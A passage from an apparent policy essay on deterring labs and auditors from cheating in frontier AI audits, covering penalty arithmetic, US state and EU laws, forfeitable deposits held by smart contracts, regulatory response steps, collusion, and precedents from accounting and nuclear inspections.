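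F also includes much more than fines. A lab that loses its certificate may lose months of sales, along with customers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would increase F for any lab with public contracts. If a three-month suspension costs the lab $100 million, that loss alone is enough to deter it at ε = 0.9.

But the loss has to be likely as well as large. If accepted excuses cut the effective ε to 0.45, F must exceed $611 million.

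If a lab cheats in every audit until the auditors catch it, it succeeds (1 − ε)/ε times on average before it loses F. Its expected gain is therefore (1 − ε)G/ε, which is less than F under the same condition as before. An expelled lab also gives up the profits of future honest audits, which adds to F.

F does not deter some cheaters. A start-up with $20 million in the bank cannot lose $56 million. A lab that expects to win a decisive race may think no later penalty will matter, and a government may care more about the model than about any fine. For these cheaters, the regulator has to rely on keeping the model off the market until it passes an audit the lab cannot rig.

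### What the law provides

Penalties in the US state laws are far too small to deter such a lab by themselves.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Detection rate needed if G is $500 million and the lab loses nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 99.8% |
| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 99.8% for the first, 99.4% for later ones |
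| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 62.5% for a lab with a turnover of $10 billion |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A lab whose buggy software built the wrong circuit could use this defence even against a valid certificate.

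Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even a $10 million maximum would have required a detection rate of 98%.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same bans and good-faith exception. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for much lower penalties. A developer that files false information in its registration also faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it leaves the information uncorrected, but only after notice and a hearing.

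Neither law requires an outside audit, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires one every year from 2028 for frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. The lab and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab may not make payment depend on the result. A lab that fails to obtain an independent audit faces the penalties in the table, so hiring an accomplice would arguably violate the law even if every sentence in the report were true. The penalty clause covers only developers, so an auditor who signs an invented report could be punished only under other laws, such as those against fraud.

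A court might count one rigged audit as several violations, for example one for each false statement. In New York or Illinois, it would have to find 20 violations for the fines to exceed $56 million.

Fines under the EU's AI Act grow with a company's turnover. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules or give the Commission incorrect or misleading information (European Commission, *Article 101*). It can also fine providers that refuse it access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A lab with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, or 3% of that turnover.

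For certain other AI systems, the Act relies on outside assessors called notified bodies. Article 99, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, sets penalties for companies that mislead notified bodies and for bodies that neglect their duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* puts the maximum fine for breaches of duty at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither the three state laws nor the EU Act's two articles on fines define a legal role for a cryptographic certificate of cheating. The Illinois law comes closest, requiring the lead auditor's signature and machine-readable summaries of risk assessments to make claims about models easier to verify. A certificate would enter a court case like any other technical evidence, with experts explaining what it proves.

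According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. It could try to use this power to require labs to publish cryptographic commitments to their models. A legislature could go further and make a valid certificate of cheating count as proof of a violation unless the accused shows otherwise.

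A regulator can use general laws to seek more than the capped fines. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, under laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The case is not about a rigged audit, and no court has ruled on the allegations, but an order to give up profits could take more from a company than a fine capped at $1 million.

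### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

A regulator that doubts it could collect a penalty later can demand the money in advance. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, analyses how this works:

1. Each participant deposits the largest amount it could have to pay.
2. The participants run the protocol.
3. The payment scheme receives a signal about what happened, such as "nobody cheated" or "the lab cheated".
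4. It returns each deposit, minus the penalty for that signal.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and pays out money according to fixed rules, can hold the deposits. If the protocol produces certificates of cheating, a certificate can trigger the payout.

Let D be the deposit and δ the amount by which cheating should leave the lab worse off on average. The deposit then has to be

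D = ((1 − ε)G + δ) / ε

With G = $500 million and ε = 0.9, a $100 million deposit makes cheating cost the lab $40 million on average. Schwartzbach proves that any self-funding scheme of this kind needs large penalties, because the largest penalty must grow in proportion to δ.

*Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) makes such deposits practical for protocols with certificates of cheating. In earlier protocols, checking a certificate meant rerunning the whole protocol, which is expensive on a blockchain. With the paper's method, the smart contract needs to check only one message. If the accuser and the accused can both answer questions, they can narrow the dispute to a single step of the calculation by repeatedly halving the part they disagree on. This takes about 30 rounds for a calculation of a billion steps.

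Three objections to requiring deposits concern their size, false blame, and the choice of judge. On size, a large lab can afford a $100 million deposit, but a small nonprofit auditor cannot. An insurer could guarantee the auditor's deposit for a fee, and would then have a reason to check the auditor's work. The auditor's deposit can also be smaller if the auditor has less to gain from cheating, though this fails if the lab is bribing the auditor.

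False blame raises the price for everyone. Schwartzbach gives the example of a $100 purchase in which an outside judge settles disputes and is wrong 10% of the time. The buyer has to deposit $225 and the seller about $56, with payments set so that an honest party loses nothing on average in a dispute. If η is the judge's error rate, the deposits grow by a factor of

(1 − η) / (1 − 2η)

A minimum deposit of $56 million would rise to about $63 million if the judge were wrong 10% of the time, and to $167 million at 40%. At 50%, no deposit would be enough, because the verdict would carry no information.

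Anyone can check a certificate mechanically, so a smart contract can handle that step. People have to decide the cases a contract can't, such as whether a missing message was sabotage or whether an auditor's prompts were too easy, and they can make mistakes or take bribes. The accuser should not receive the whole forfeited deposit, because that would give them a reason to steal the lab's signing key and forge a certificate.

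Deposits also cannot deter cheating that cannot be detected. Schwartzbach proves that payments can produce any desired set of incentives only if the scheme can infer essentially everything that happened. If a lab commits to a substitute model from the start, the scheme cannot detect the substitution, and the lab gets its deposit back.

### The order of action

The regulator should first take reversible steps to prevent further harm, and wait to impose any lasting penalties until it has heard the accused.

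1. Preserve the evidence. The regulator timestamps the certificate and the public record, and orders the lab and the auditors to keep all models, prompts and logs. This comes first because a lab that expects an investigation can delete its files within minutes.
2. Suspend the certificate. Let p be the probability that the lab cheated, H the daily harm from leaving a bad model certified, and C the daily loss to an innocent lab. Suspension makes sense if pH > (1 − p)C. With a valid certificate of cheating, p might be 99%, so the regulator should suspend unless C is more than 99 times H. If hospitals or other critical services depend on the model, it can stop new sales at once and give existing users time to switch.
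3. Hear the accused. The lab should get the full evidence and a short deadline, say two weeks. It may know of a stolen key or a faulty software update that investigators missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence an audit's conclusions.
4. Run the audit again without the cheater. The regulator still needs to know whether the model is safe, and proof of cheating does not settle that. The new audit needs fresh prompts, because a cheater may have read the old ones.
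5. Re-examine the cheater's earlier audits. At ε = 0.9, a lab that always cheats succeeds only 0.11 times on average before the auditors catch it, but at ε = 0.1 it succeeds nine times. The less often a protocol detects cheating, the further back the regulator should look.
6. Notify those who relied on the results. Customers, insurers and other regulators will already know of the suspension. They now need to learn which earlier results still stand, which have failed, and which nobody has rechecked yet.
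7. Penalise the cheater and set terms for its return. By now the regulator can estimate the gain and knows whether the cheat was an isolated case. The terms might include new signing keys, an outside review of the lab's software, a larger deposit, and a higher detection rate in its next few audits.

Suspension would cause fewer disputes if the certificate provided for it. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. One assumption could be that there is no valid evidence of cheating in the audit. If such evidence emerged, the certificate would lapse without anyone being found guilty. The Illinois law requires the lab to publish each audit report with appropriate redactions, but it doesn't provide for reports to lapse automatically or include a procedure for withdrawing one that turns out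 to be false.

### Cheating labs, cheating auditors and collusion

The same steps lead to different measures depending on who cheated.

| | The lab cheated | An auditor cheated | They cheated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | The model's certificate | The auditor's accreditation, and certificates that depend on its results | All of these |
| Run again | With the lab's model under outside control | With a replacement auditor | With new auditors that the regulator chooses, and the model under outside control |
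| Re-examine | The lab's other models | The auditor's other clients | Every audit in which either took part |
| Penalise | Take back profits, forfeit the deposit, impose a fine | Withdraw accreditation, forfeit the deposit, impose a fine | Make the total loss exceed the joint gain |

If the lab cheated, the regulator must still involve it in the audit, because nobody else has the model. But the regulator can remove the lab's control over the audit, for example by running it on secure hardware in a guarded building or by demanding a zero-knowledge proof of the score. If the lab refuses, the model stays uncertified.

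If auditor B invented results without the lab's knowledge, the lab loses its certificate through no fault of its own. B should therefore pay for the new audit, and the regulator should put the lab at the front of the queue. The regulator should also recheck B's audits of other clients. If B invented results in 4 of its 40 earlier audits, rechecking 20 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

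Penalties for auditors could resemble those in accounting law. *Business and Professions Code section 5116.2* (Public.Law) lets California fine an accounting firm up to $1 million for a first violation of certain professional rules and up to $5 million for later ones. For individuals, the limits are $50,000 and $100,000. Withdrawing an audit firm's accreditation may hurt it far more than a fine, since it could no longer do business.

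Collusion is the hardest form of cheating to deter because the lab can share its gain. A $1 million fine does little to deter an auditor whom the lab has paid $20 million. Neither will report the other, so only outside checks can expose them. If those checks succeed 10% of the time, the joint loss has to exceed $4.5 billion. The regulator can raise the chance of detection, ε, by promising leniency to whichever confesses first. If one of them then confesses in half of all cases, independently of the outside checks, ε rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the joint loss has to exceed only about $409 million.

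A certificate against the lab and another against the auditor show that both broke the rules, but not that they had an agreement. Investigators need evidence such as payments, messages or leaked prompts to show an agreement.

### How the steps worked in two other fields

In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shut down BF Borgers, an accounting firm whose deficient audits were used in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing companies that report to the SEC.

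After investigating, the SEC did almost everything else on a single day. It announced the ban and the fines, and its staff told the firm's clients to hire new auditors. The clients had to decide for themselves whether their earlier filings needed correcting.

The case supports suspending a cheating auditor quickly and announcing the suspension before the review is complete. An AI regulator's announcement should list every certificate that might be affected, and details can follow later. The case also shows that an auditor's cheating harms its clients, since hundreds of them needed new auditors at once. Few organisations can audit frontier AI, so a regulator should arrange for replacements before it needs them.

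A party accused of cheating may try to leave the system that inspects it, as North Korea did in 1993. The year before, North Korea had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several operations, which meant that the declaration was incomplete. The agency asked for an explanation and, in February 1993, demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the IAEA's board found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

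Events in the North Korean case roughly followed the order of the steps above. Inspectors secured the evidence, heard the accused, tried to check again and notified the countries that relied on the inspections. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions at that time, and in 2006 the country tested a nuclear weapon. The inspectors had detected the false declaration, so ε was high, but the penalty F was too small compared with what North Korea expected to gain.

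A regulator has more power over a company than the IAEA had over a state, because it can ban the model from its market, but it has less power over a lab that uses its model only internally or can move abroad. The rules should therefore give leaving the audit scheme the same consequences as a refusal, and the regulator should hold the deposit until it finishes examining the lab's earlier audits.

### Automatic penalties and full publicity

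An automatic penalty is hard to lobby against. A regulator may hesitate to punish a company that employs thousands of people or supplies the government, and labs will count on this. If a program takes the deposit as soon as someone submits a valid certificate, the lab knows in advance what cheating will cost. The penalty also comes faster than a court case, which can take years when a model may be obsolete in months.

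But a program that imposes penalties automatically would also punish a lab whose signing key was stolen, and it would treat a harmless software error like deliberate fraud. Competitors have more reason to steal a key if they can use it to cost a lab $100 million. Very harsh automatic penalties may also make auditors reluctant to report what they find. The US state laws do not allow automatic fines, because an attorney general has to sue and the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

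The regulator can get most of the benefit of automation by automating only the steps it can undo. A valid certificate of cheating would immediately suspend the lab's certification and freeze its deposit. The lab would forfeit the deposit if it did not contest the certificate by the deadline or lost at the hearing. The regulator would set any further fine itself.

Publishing a finding of cheating adds to F and takes the regulator almost no effort. It also lets customers protect themselves and outsiders see whether the regulator treats all labs alike. A certificate of the kind Asharov and Orlandi designed does not expose the prompts, so the need to keep them secret is no reason to withhold it.

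Full publicity has risks, though they don't come from the certificate itself. Details of how the lab cheated could teach others to do the same, and the failed prompts could show attackers how to misuse the model. Customers may also abandon an innocent lab before it can respond. While audits are mostly voluntary, labs that fear public disgrace may refuse to take part, though a legal duty such as the one in Illinois would prevent them from refusing.

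The regulator should immediately publish the name of the accused, the certificate of cheating and the list of suspended certifications, and state clearly that the hearing has not yet taken place. It can withhold the technical details until others have fixed the same weakness, but should announce a date by which it will release them. If the accusation proves false, it should post the correction on the same public bulletin board and send it to everyone who received the original notice.
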